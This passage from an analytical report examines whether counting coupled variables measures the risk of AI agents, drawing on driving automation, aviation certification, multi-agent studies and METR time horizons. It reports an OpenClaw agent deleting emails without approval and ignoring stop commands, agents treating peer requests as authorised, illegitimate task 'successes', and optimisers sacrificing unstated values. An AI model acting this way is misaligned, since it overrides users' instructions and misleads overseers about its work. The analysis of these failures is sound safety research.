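| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and handles its own failures | Doesn't need to take over in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could | Doesn't need to take over |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed but slows behind other vehicles, is a Level 1 system. Combining it with lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane, makes a Level 2 system.

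Only the steps up to Level 2 add controlled variables. A Level 5 car controls the same steering, accelerator and brakes as a Level 2 car. The main change at Level 3 is that the system takes over monitoring the road from the driver, and at Level 4 it also has to cope when something goes wrong. The upper SAE levels depend on the person's role, as does the scale from Feng and colleagues in the first section.

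Steering and speed are coupled. On a bend of radius r, a car moving at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, so taking the bend 40% faster requires almost twice as much grip. A system that controls both has the safer option of slowing down for the bend, which a system that controls only the steering lacks. Joint control gave the website agent a similar option, since it could reduce the connections per server.

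### Does adding lane centring prevent crashes?

Lane centring could in theory prevent cars from drifting into other vehicles or off the road. The clearest test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which compared cars with different features. IIHS (2024) reports these reductions in police-reported crashes in which a Nissan Rogue hit the vehicle ahead:

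| Features | Crash rate compared with cars without these features |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| Partial automation, which adds lane centring | 62% lower |

The crash rate in the last row is about 17% below the rate in the row above, but IIHS's Jessica Cicchino found reasons to doubt that automating the second variable caused the difference. The apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have less use for the system. Below 37 mph, the lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

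Insurance claims showed no additional benefit from either adaptive cruise control or lane centring in the Nissans. In BMW and Mini cars, warning and emergency braking were associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding lane centring brought no further statistically significant reduction. Neither the crash reports nor the claims recorded whether the automation was on. The cars were five to eleven years old when IIHS published the results, so newer systems may do better.

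The studies therefore found no clear benefit from adding lane centring, but they also don't show that it made the cars more dangerous. This is weak evidence against the idea that each additional controlled variable adds risk.

Cars with more driver assistance features sometimes have fewer crashes. In IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), which covers Mazda cars from 2015 to 2023, emergency braking alone was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims, and the largest bundle of features with 39% fewer. That bundle included adaptive cruise control but not lane centring. Cars with larger bundles were also newer and had better versions of the older features, so the number of features can't account for the whole difference.

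Many of the features in those bundles intervene only in an emergency, so drivers have little reason to stop paying attention, but partial automation works continuously. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E was controlling its own steering and speed while its driver was supposed to watch the road.

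In February 2024, one of these cars hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford driver had been looking at the infotainment screen. Ford's monitoring system tracked the driver's gaze, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing both drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired and had probably been using a phone. The monitoring system couldn't tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

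Neither car recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the automatic steering interfered with the automatic speed control. The important coupling was between the automation and the driver's attention. With adaptive cruise control alone, a driver still has to steer and so has a good reason to keep looking ahead. Hands-free lane centring removes that reason but still depends on the driver to spot a stationary car.

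The NTSB also criticised Ford for allowing drivers to turn off automatic emergency braking and for not requiring active speed assistance whenever partial automation was on. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many systems across the industry would operate with important safety features turned off or with occupants not wearing seat belts. Preventing this requires rules about which settings can be combined, and permission systems for AI agents usually lack such rules.

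*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied Waymo's Level 4 cars, which carry passengers without anyone at the wheel. Per mile, the cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years, and they rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The study didn't compare them with Level 2 cars. A count of controlled variables would put Level 2 and Level 4 cars in the same category, although only Level 2 cars depend on an attentive driver.

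### How many interacting variables can a person follow?

People who supervise automation may be able to keep only a limited number of interactions in mind. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested for such a limit using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others.

For the website agent from the first section, for example, adding servers causes errors only if each server keeps many database connections open, which is a two-way interaction. It becomes three-way if the servers must also share a database for this to happen, and four-way if the errors also depend on the time of day.

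*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) describes an experiment in which 30 academics looked at bar graphs and completed partial descriptions of the interactions shown. The task was designed to be hard to split into smaller problems, so participants had to consider all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction participants did no better than chance. One reported that "everything fell apart and I had to go back".

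Halford and colleagues concluded that four interacting variables are about the most a person can process at once. Halford warned that overloaded workers might give up or, more seriously, simplify the task by leaving something out.

A person can check ten independent settings one at a time, so the limit found in the experiment depends more on coupling than on the number of settings. Experienced operators may also be able to oversee more than four coupled settings, because they can learn to recognise common combinations as a single pattern, whereas the participants were doing an unfamiliar puzzle.

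Displays can reduce the load further. A flight director combines the plane's speed, position, drift and course into a single cue that the pilot follows. But a pilot can follow the cue without noticing that it is based on the wrong mode or route, and the FAA lists this as a common error. A dashboard for an AI agent could simplify supervision in the same way and carry the same risk.

### How often people approve what an agent proposes

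Supervisors of AI agents often face a series of small decisions instead of one complicated one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier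 blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who relies on people to catch dangerous combinations. These commands were each dangerous on their own, and someone who approves one is even less likely to notice when two harmless-looking commands conflict.

The way an agent presents its actions may affect how people review them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows several changes together, so the user can see how they interact. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they are better at finding dangers in plans.

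### Certification by severity

The case against grading automation by its axes is strongest in aviation itself, because regulators there use a different scale. The rule for the systems on large passenger aircraft, section 25.1309 of the US regulations, appears among the related requirements in the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1B* (2006), its guidance on autopilots and similar systems. Under that rule, engineers work out what would happen if a system failed, and the worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be. The usual targets are as follows:

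| Worst effect of the failure | Acceptable average frequency |
|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins or a much heavier workload for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

Regulators also don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic. The number of axes isn't part of the scale, so a single-axis system that could put a plane into an unrecoverable roll would have to meet a stricter target than a three-axis system whose worst failure only increased the pilots' workload. Severity is therefore an obvious alternative to the number of coupled variables for deciding how much evidence an AI agent should need.

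Engineers who take this approach still have to assess how the systems are coupled, as well as each system separately. Suppose that a plane has two computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, they will fail together about 10,000 times as often, even though each computer is itself as reliable as before.

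These calculations require failure rates, which are hard to obtain for software that learns its behaviour from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing separate guidance for such software. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning recommends checks on the training data and the learning process, and sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 systems can make decisions and act with little or no human oversight. Like the upper SAE levels, these levels depend on how people and the system share the work, not on how many variables the system controls. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

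## Is it safer to divide control among several agents?

A company could stay within a limit on how many variables each agent controls and still automate everything by using more agents. On the website from the first section, one agent would set the number of servers and another the number of connections per server. If both acted at the same time, one could move to 12 servers and the other to 50 connections per server. The total of 600 connections would exceed the shared database's limit of 520, the same failure a single careless agent would cause.

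If the connection agent acts second and looks up the number of servers before making its change, it can work out that 12 servers can have at most 43 connections each. The outcome depends on what each agent knows about the other's changes, and on whether anything checks the changes together.

Dividing control helps to contain damage, because an agent that malfunctions or obeys a hostile message can directly change only its own share of the variables. But agents may be able to use one another's permissions by sending requests. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as already authorised. If the server agent can get 50 connections by requesting them, the limit on its own permissions gives little protection, and the two agents together have the same unsafe combination of permissions as a single agent with both sets.

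### Dependency graphs and colouring

*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) works out when agents working on separate parts of a problem produce a good overall result. Each agent owns one block of a shared solution, such as a module of a program or the routes of three robots. In each round, every agent looks for a better version of its own block while the other blocks stay fixed. A coordinator then scores each proposal by its effect on F, the loss for the whole solution (lower is better), and decides which to accept.

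The coordinator uses a dependency graph, which has a point for each block and a line between two blocks whenever some part of the loss depends on both. For example, the loss

F = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)²

links block 1 to block 2 and to block 3, but doesn't link blocks 2 and 3 to each other. The coordinator then colours the graph so that linked blocks have different colours. Two colours are enough here, because blocks 2 and 3 can share one.

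Blocks of the same colour share no part of the loss, so if several of them change at once, their improvements add up. Suppose the proposals for blocks 1, 2 and 3 would lower the loss by 4, 3 and 2 on their own. The coordinator accepts the proposals for blocks 2 and 3, which together lower the loss by 5, and discards the one for block 1.

With κ colours, the coordinator keeps at least 1/κ of the improvement available in each round, so this guarantee weakens as coupling requires more colours. Uncoupled blocks need only one colour and can all change at once. If every block is linked to every other, each needs its own colour and only one can safely change per round. As with industrial control loops, the links matter more than the number of agents. A graph never needs more colours than one plus the largest number of links at any point, so a hundred agents with at most three links each need no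 more than four colours.

Two small examples from Ilin and Richtárik show what can go wrong when two agents each decide whether to change their own block:

| Loss when | Neither changes | Only one changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes clash | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only a joint change helps | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, each change helps on its own but the two together make things worse, as when two robots take the same shortcut. The website's settings clash in this way. Colouring prevents this because the coordinator never accepts both changes in the same round.

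In the second row, the agents are stuck because neither can find an improvement alone. Neither proposes a change, so the coordinator has nothing to combine. This can happen when two modules share an interface that works only if somebody edits both. The website can get stuck too. With 13 servers and 40 connections each, the database is full. Fifteen servers with 34 connections each would fit, but the server agent can't add a server without causing errors, and the connection agent has no reason of its own to cut connections. The system can escape only if one agent controls both settings or the connection agent accepts a temporary loss.

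### Corrections for effects on other agents

A coordinator can reject a harmful proposal, but the rejection doesn't tell the agent what to try next. Ilin and Richtárik therefore add a correction to each agent's own objective, L. If the agent changes its block from x to u, the exact correction is

R = (change in F) − (L(u) − L(x))

The correction is the part of the effect on the whole solution that the agent's own objective misses. Suppose a module passes its tests but returns its output in a format that another module can't read. Repairing the format raises the agent's local loss by 1 and lowers the overall loss by 1, so the correction is −1 − 1 = −2. Adding this to the local loss gives a net change of −1, so the agent prefers the repair.

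Ilin and Richtárik prove that, on average, each round closes at least a fraction μq/κ of the remaining gap to the best solution, minus an allowance for errors in the corrections. Here q is the share of the available improvement that the agents find, and μ measures how much of the gap they could close by changing one block at a time. In a trap, μ is zero, so the guarantee disappears. If the corrections stay inaccurate, the agents are not guaranteed to reach the best solution, however long each one searches.

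### Nine robots and three agents

Ilin and Richtárik tested the method on nine robots that had to reach their goals on a 16 × 16 grid with walls. Agents running GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote out each robot's moves for up to 48 time steps. The loss was the sum of the robots' arrival times, plus 100 for each collision and at least 100 for each robot that didn't arrive.

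In the team version, three agents controlled three robots each. When the coordinator found a collision between robots of different agents, it reported the collision, and each agent could then see the other robot's route from that point on. This information was the correction. The table covers two maps. The gap is how far the final plan's loss was above the lowest possible loss.

| | Safe plans | Average gap, map 1 | Average gap, map 2 |
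|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all nine robots | 39 of 40 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| Three such agents in parallel, keeping the best answer | 37 of 40 | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| Team of three with corrections | 40 of 40 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Team of three without corrections | 2 of 20 | 313.1 | 181.4 |

The team with corrections made better plans than the single agent, but it was hardly any safer. On the second map, the difference in average gaps could be due to chance, although the team's median was clearly better.

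Each team agent could set more variables at once than the single agent could. A team agent could rewrite all three of its routes at once, while the single agent saw all nine robots but replaced only one route in each answer. Ilin and Richtárik chose this set-up for the single agent because it was the most reliable version they tried. The comparison therefore isn't quite between controlling three robots and controlling nine.

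The last row of the table is the most informative. On the first map, all ten runs without corrections delivered every robot but left between one and five collisions, always between robots of different agents. Excluding collision penalties, the average gap was only 3.1, so each agent had done its own part very well. In six of the ten runs, the plan stopped changing with collisions still in it because every agent's routes were already the best possible for its own robots, so assessing the agents separately would have revealed no problem.

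The coordinator checked every proposal in those runs too. It accepted some that led to collisions because delivering a robot lowered the loss by more than a collision raised it. A check on the whole system is only as strict as the measure it uses, and for real robots it might have to reject any plan that includes a collision.

The coordinator normally accepted one agent's changes per round and discarded the rest, because any two agents' robots could collide. In another version, it scored all seven combinations of the three agents' proposals and accepted the best. This cut the average search time by about 30%, and every final plan was safe. With more agents, the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does for control loops. But if agents interact only in pairs, the coordinator can calculate the result of every combination from checks on single proposals and pairs, which for ten agents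 takes 55 checks instead of 1,023.

The amount of coupling also changed during a run. In the first round on the first map, 34 of 58 pairs of proposals conflicted. Once a plan was safe, usually no more than one agent still had an improvement to propose, so conflicts were rare. A trial that started from a nearly finished plan would have shown almost no interaction.

Division helped more when it followed a natural boundary. Ilin and Richtárik combined the two maps into a two-floor building with 18 robots and six agents, three per floor. Robots on different floors never met. The median search took 1,200 seconds for the single agent and 595 for the team, and the median gap was 22.5 for the single agent and 11 for the team. The team's figures come from pairing up its earlier runs on the separate maps.

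These experiments don't show that it is safe to give each agent direct control of its own variables. The agents only wrote plans, and the coordinator could calculate the exact loss of any combination before accepting it. The agents divided the work of finding a solution, but one program still decided what all nine robots would do. Agents that act directly on a live system have no such check unless someone builds one, and an exact measure of the whole system's performance is rarely available outside a simulation.

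### What agents lose when each sees half the problem

Dividing control often means dividing information as well. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects performance. The researchers created 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules, and split each one so that neither half was enough to solve it. They gave one half to each of two copies of the same model and let the copies exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. They compared the pair's score with that of a single copy that had the whole puzzle, using 11 models and 50 attempts at each kind.

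On average, the pairs scored about 28% lower than the single agent. To find out why, Sun and colleagues also gave one agent both halves separately, so that it had to combine them but could do so without communicating with another agent.

| Average score (maximum 1) | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, one half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths and mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
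| Relationships and graphs | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Schedules and other constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

A single agent performed only slightly worse when it had to combine the halves itself. Between 80% and 86% of the total loss in performance appeared only when two agents had to combine them through conversation. In failed attempts, agents often stated facts that neither half contained, didn't ask for what they were missing, didn't write down a combined picture, or accepted an answer without checking it. In one maze, an agent drew a combined map with a wall in a certain cell, then listed the same cell as open when it checked its route, and ended the conversation before its partner could object.

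Instructions to cite sources, ask questions, combine both views and recheck the answer partly fixed these habits, recovering about 38% of the loss. More capable models also lost less. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 as a pair, a loss of about 6%, and stronger models have come out since. On the scheduling and constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than a single copy. But a weak partner can still lower a strong model's score. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76 together.

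Sun and colleagues divided what the agents could see, not what they could change. An organisation can let every agent read all the relevant settings but change only its own. That should avoid part of this loss, but it also exposes more data to each agent, which can create the leaks that the permission policies discussed earlier are meant to prevent.

### Answers that make sense only separately

Each agent's answer can be reasonable even when the combined answer is impossible. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of four agents forecasting which sector would produce the largest US AI start-up IPO of 2026. Each agent estimated the probability for one sector without knowing that the four sectors covered every possibility. The probabilities should have added up to 1 but came to 2.5.

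Kotawala measures incoherence as the distance from the combined answer to the nearest set of probabilities that obeys the rules. For m outcomes, of which exactly one must happen, the distance is usually

ε = |p₁ + … + pₘ − 1| / √m

In the example, this is 1.5 divided by 2, or 0.75. Kotawala also proves that checking each agent separately is enough for every possible input only if no rule connects one agent's answers to another's. This is close to Spera's result about permissions, but Kotawala also measures how large the failure is.

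In a test on 20 questions of this kind, the agents' average incoherence was 0.519 when each saw only its own outcome. It fell to 0.298 after they saw the full list of outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and one another's first answers. For four outcomes, that would correspond to the probabilities' total falling from about 2.0 to about 1.6. Incoherence fell on 16 questions, rose on three, and remained above zero on all 20. The agents received the rule and the other answers together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

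More capable models reduced the incoherence but did not eliminate it. On a larger set of such questions, Kotawala found some incoherence in 94% of cases with mid-range models and 97.8% with frontier models, although the average amount fell from 0.118 to 0.072. Using several different models accounts for part of the incoherence, but 22% to 60% of it remained when every agent ran the same mid-range model, depending on the type of question.

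Putting one component in charge of the whole answer worked much better. A short calculation that moves the combined answer to the nearest coherent one removed the incoherence almost instantly, provided someone had specified the rule. In the four-sector example, the calculation subtracts 0.375 from each estimate if none is too small. A frontier reasoning model that could question the other agents and submit all the answers also left no incoherence in 200 trials, but it needed nearly seven times as many calls to the agents.

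These are forecasts, not control actions, but shared limits such as a joint budget work in much the same way.

### Agreement without negotiation

Agents may not need to talk much if they all have the same information. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested groups of two to six robots on 100 maps. Each robot had its own copy of the same language model, and each copy received the same map and table of distances. The robots ranked their goals and exchanged the rankings once. When two or more wanted the same goal or square, each independently named the robot that should have it.

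The agents agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts for five of the seven models. The rate was 99.0% for the best model, Gemma 4 12B, and 60.6% for the worst, Llama 3.1 8B. Two agents choosing at random would agree half the time. With Gemma 4 12B, the agreed choices also got all the robots to their goals slightly faster than a fixed rule that always favoured the lowest-numbered robot, in an average of 13.78 steps rather than 14.06. The best possible assignment took 13.17.

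This is good evidence that shared information can replace much of the negotiation. But the task was simple, because the prompts described the agents' exact conflict and listed the downside of each choice. The website's agents would first have to discover that they share a database.

Using identical models helps agents agree on who goes first, but it makes them worse at catching one another's mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues recommend different models for agents that check or vote on one another's work.

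### Long tasks and handoffs

Dividing a task can also help because agents tend to get worse as their records of earlier steps grow longer. A new agent starts with a clean record, but information may be lost in the handoff. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares these two effects. In its simplest model, where each agent performs one step, dividing the task works better beyond a certain length only if a single agent's performance eventually falls by more than one handoff would reduce it. On a task that involved reconciling financial ledgers, measurements of the two effects correctly predicted that a chain of agents doing five steps each would do better at every length tested.

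Coupling between steps makes handoffs harder. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that teams were more likely than single agents to get stuck waiting for one another on programming tasks whose steps depended heavily on earlier ones. On research and everyday tasks, where steps depended less on each other, single agents were more likely than teams to skip steps or stop too early. Both results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

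Breakdowns between agents are common. Albayaydh and colleagues report that Cemri and colleagues studied seven multi-agent systems and found that teams often did little better than a single agent. About 37% of the failures came from conflicting assumptions, missing information and similar problems between agents, and about 42% from poor specifications and system design.

To reduce these failures, Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents pass information in a fixed form instead of free text. In their example, one agent asks another to book a trip to Sydney but doesn't mention the departure city or the class of travel. The second agent guesses and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request had come in a form, the agent would have seen that two fields were empty and asked for the missing details. The website's agents could use a form with a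 field for the total number of database connections after the change.

A limit on each agent's dimension of control is therefore easy to satisfy without reducing coordination risk. A better limit would apply to all the variables a team of agents can change in the same period, and agents would count as separate only if their variables are uncoupled. If a coordinator approves the combined changes, it has joint control and needs the same evidence as a single agent that controls all the variables.

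### One controller for 19 magnetic coils

Some automated systems have successfully controlled many coupled variables without dividing them among several agents. In *Nature* in 2022, Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a single neural network had controlled all 19 magnetic coils of TCV, a Swiss tokamak. A tokamak is a fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas, away from its walls.

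The coils are coupled because each one affects the plasma's position, its shape and the current flowing through it. Conventionally, engineers use separate controllers for quantities such as the plasma's vertical position and current, and have to design them carefully so that they don't interfere. The neural network instead set the voltages of all 19 coils together, 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

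The researchers limited the risk at each stage:

- **Training:** the network learned entirely in a simulator, where a run ended if it broke limits such as the maximum coil current. The researchers also penalised it for entering conditions that the simulator modelled poorly.
- **Start of an experiment:** the conventional controller created the plasma and handed over to the network at a set time.
- **Operation:** the network no longer learned or changed, and each experiment lasted only a few seconds.

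DeepMind and its partners later improved the method. In 2023, Tracey and colleagues reported that it controlled the plasma's shape up to 65% more accurately in simulation and trained at least three times faster on new tasks. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to work on controlling SPARC, a larger tokamak Commonwealth was building in Massachusetts.

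### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google took longer to hand over control of its data centres' cooling. Pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect one another, and their best settings also depend on the weather and the computers' workload. In 2016, DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut cooling energy by up to 40% in a test at one data centre. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the system controlled about 120 variables.

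At first, Google used the system to recommend actions, which human operators reviewed and carried out. The operators found that this took too much effort, and in 2018 Google announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different combinations of actions, and chose the combination that should use the least energy within safety limits.

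Google described several safeguards. The system discarded actions when it was not confident in its predictions. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's own control system checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could switch back to the conventional automatic rules at any time. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions, accepting smaller savings. Average savings rose from about 12% to about 30% over roughly the first nine months. In 2022, Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane described tests of a similar approach in two other facilities, which saved about 9% and 13%.

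Each system had one narrow job, a fixed set of inputs and a numerical measure of success. Neither was a language-model agent, and neither could install a new tool or reinterpret its instructions. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a general-purpose agent would handle the same number of variables.

They do show that joint control shouldn't be ruled out just because many variables are coupled. Both systems also went through extensive trials of joint control before they took over, one in a simulator and the other by making recommendations that people reviewed. When Google moved from advice to direct control, the safeguards it described limited how far the system could move the settings but did not limit how many settings it could change.

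## Is this only task difficulty or reversibility under another name?

Organisations that deploy agents might prefer a more familiar measure, such as how difficult an agent's tasks are or how easily someone can undo its mistakes. Counting variables and measuring their coupling is worth the effort only if it reveals risks that those measures miss.

### How METR measures difficulty

The best-known measure of task difficulty for AI agents is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the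 agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. One way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports new measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

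A 50% chance of success is too low for most permissions, and horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for publicly available models in early 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. A curve through these points has β = 2/3 and reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. This is a rough extrapolation, and METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. Even at 99%, an agent that made 200 changes a day would get about two wrong.

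The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if they were systematically off by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR designed the tasks in its established suite to be self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, but real work is often messier. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded on its own research work. The time horizon also doesn't measure what an agent could damage when it fails, or how it succeeds. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate on tasks longer than eight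 hours.

### Does task length already reflect coupling?

METR's definition of a task gives sceptics a good argument that coupling is only task difficulty under another name. A task must be a coherent piece of work that nobody can trivially split into independent parts, so METR treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. If such tasks are long largely because their parts interact, METR's time horizon may already measure the effect of coupling.

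Under the same definition, the time horizon doesn't measure scale. An agent with a one-hour horizon would get the same rating whether it did one hour-long task a day or a thousand at once.

Task length also leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a person needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

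Agents' success also depends on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

These results show that something besides length affects success, but they don't show that it is the number of variables or the coupling between them. Agents might do better at some kinds of work because they are more familiar with them. The most suggestive evidence comes from older tests of tool use, where Albayaydh and colleagues report that failure rates rose with the size and variety of the tool set. But a larger set also makes it harder to pick the right tool, which a sceptic would call ordinary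 difficulty.

### A proof and an inbox

Difficulty and dimension of control clearly differ in extreme cases. Proving a famous open theorem is very hard, and the proof may have thousands of interdependent steps. But the agent needs to change only one file, and a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, accepts or rejects the result. If the proof is wrong, the agent has wasted some computing time.

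Clearing an inbox takes little skill. A person can deal with most messages in seconds, so by METR's definition it is a very short task repeated thousands of times. But the agent can change thousands of messages, and some of its mistakes may destroy ones the owner needs.

In February 2026, TechCrunch reported on an incident of this kind involving Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and had told it to wait for approval before acting. It started deleting emails anyway and continued after Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop. Yue had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it.

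The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and lost the instruction to wait.

Coupling doesn't appear to have caused this failure, since deleting one email barely changes the effect of deleting another. If Yue was right, the size of the inbox caused it indirectly, by making the record too long. The incident is a reason to test agents at full scale, and it supports the proposal only to the extent that the number of variables is a proxy for scale. A permission system that blocked every deletion until Yue approved it would have worked for an inbox of any size.

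### Variables missing from the objective

The main theoretical reason to count variables comes from a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the website Edge. Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is dangerous if people care about any of those variables. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that such omissions are normal, because designers cannot specify everything they want, just as lawyers cannot write a contract that covers every situation.

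Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this claim. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the agent's objective mentions only some of them. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- The attributes share a limit, so once the agent reaches it, more of one means less of another.
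- The agent pushes its objective as high as it can, and nobody changes the objective.
- Moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person.
- At least one of the missing attributes can fall very far.

Under these conditions, the agent eventually pushes the person's welfare below any level chosen in advance, provided that the missing attribute can fall far enough. This happens however the agent optimises and whichever attributes the designer leaves out, even if only one is missing.

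Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and quality start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7:

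| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system improves things at first, because revenue and quality were too low, but makes them worse after the second row. The last step raises the objective by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.86. The loss is limited here only because the attributes can't fall below zero.

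The theorem supports measuring coupling more than it supports counting variables. The system sacrifices diversity and well-being to increase revenue and quality because all four attributes share one limit. If each had its own limit, reducing diversity or well-being would gain the system nothing. The attributes in the theorem are also things a person values, which are different from the things an agent can change. Whether an agent can do this kind of damage depends on whether any variable it controls affects something missing from its objective, not on how many variables it controls.

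Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that certain restrictions on the agent prevent the loss. If the agent has to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, any improvement in a suitable objective is a real improvement. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what matters. Alternatively, a person can keep updating the objective while the agent works slowly enough for the updates to keep up. This works only if the agent doesn't waste resources and its objective covers the attributes where a small change currently matters most.

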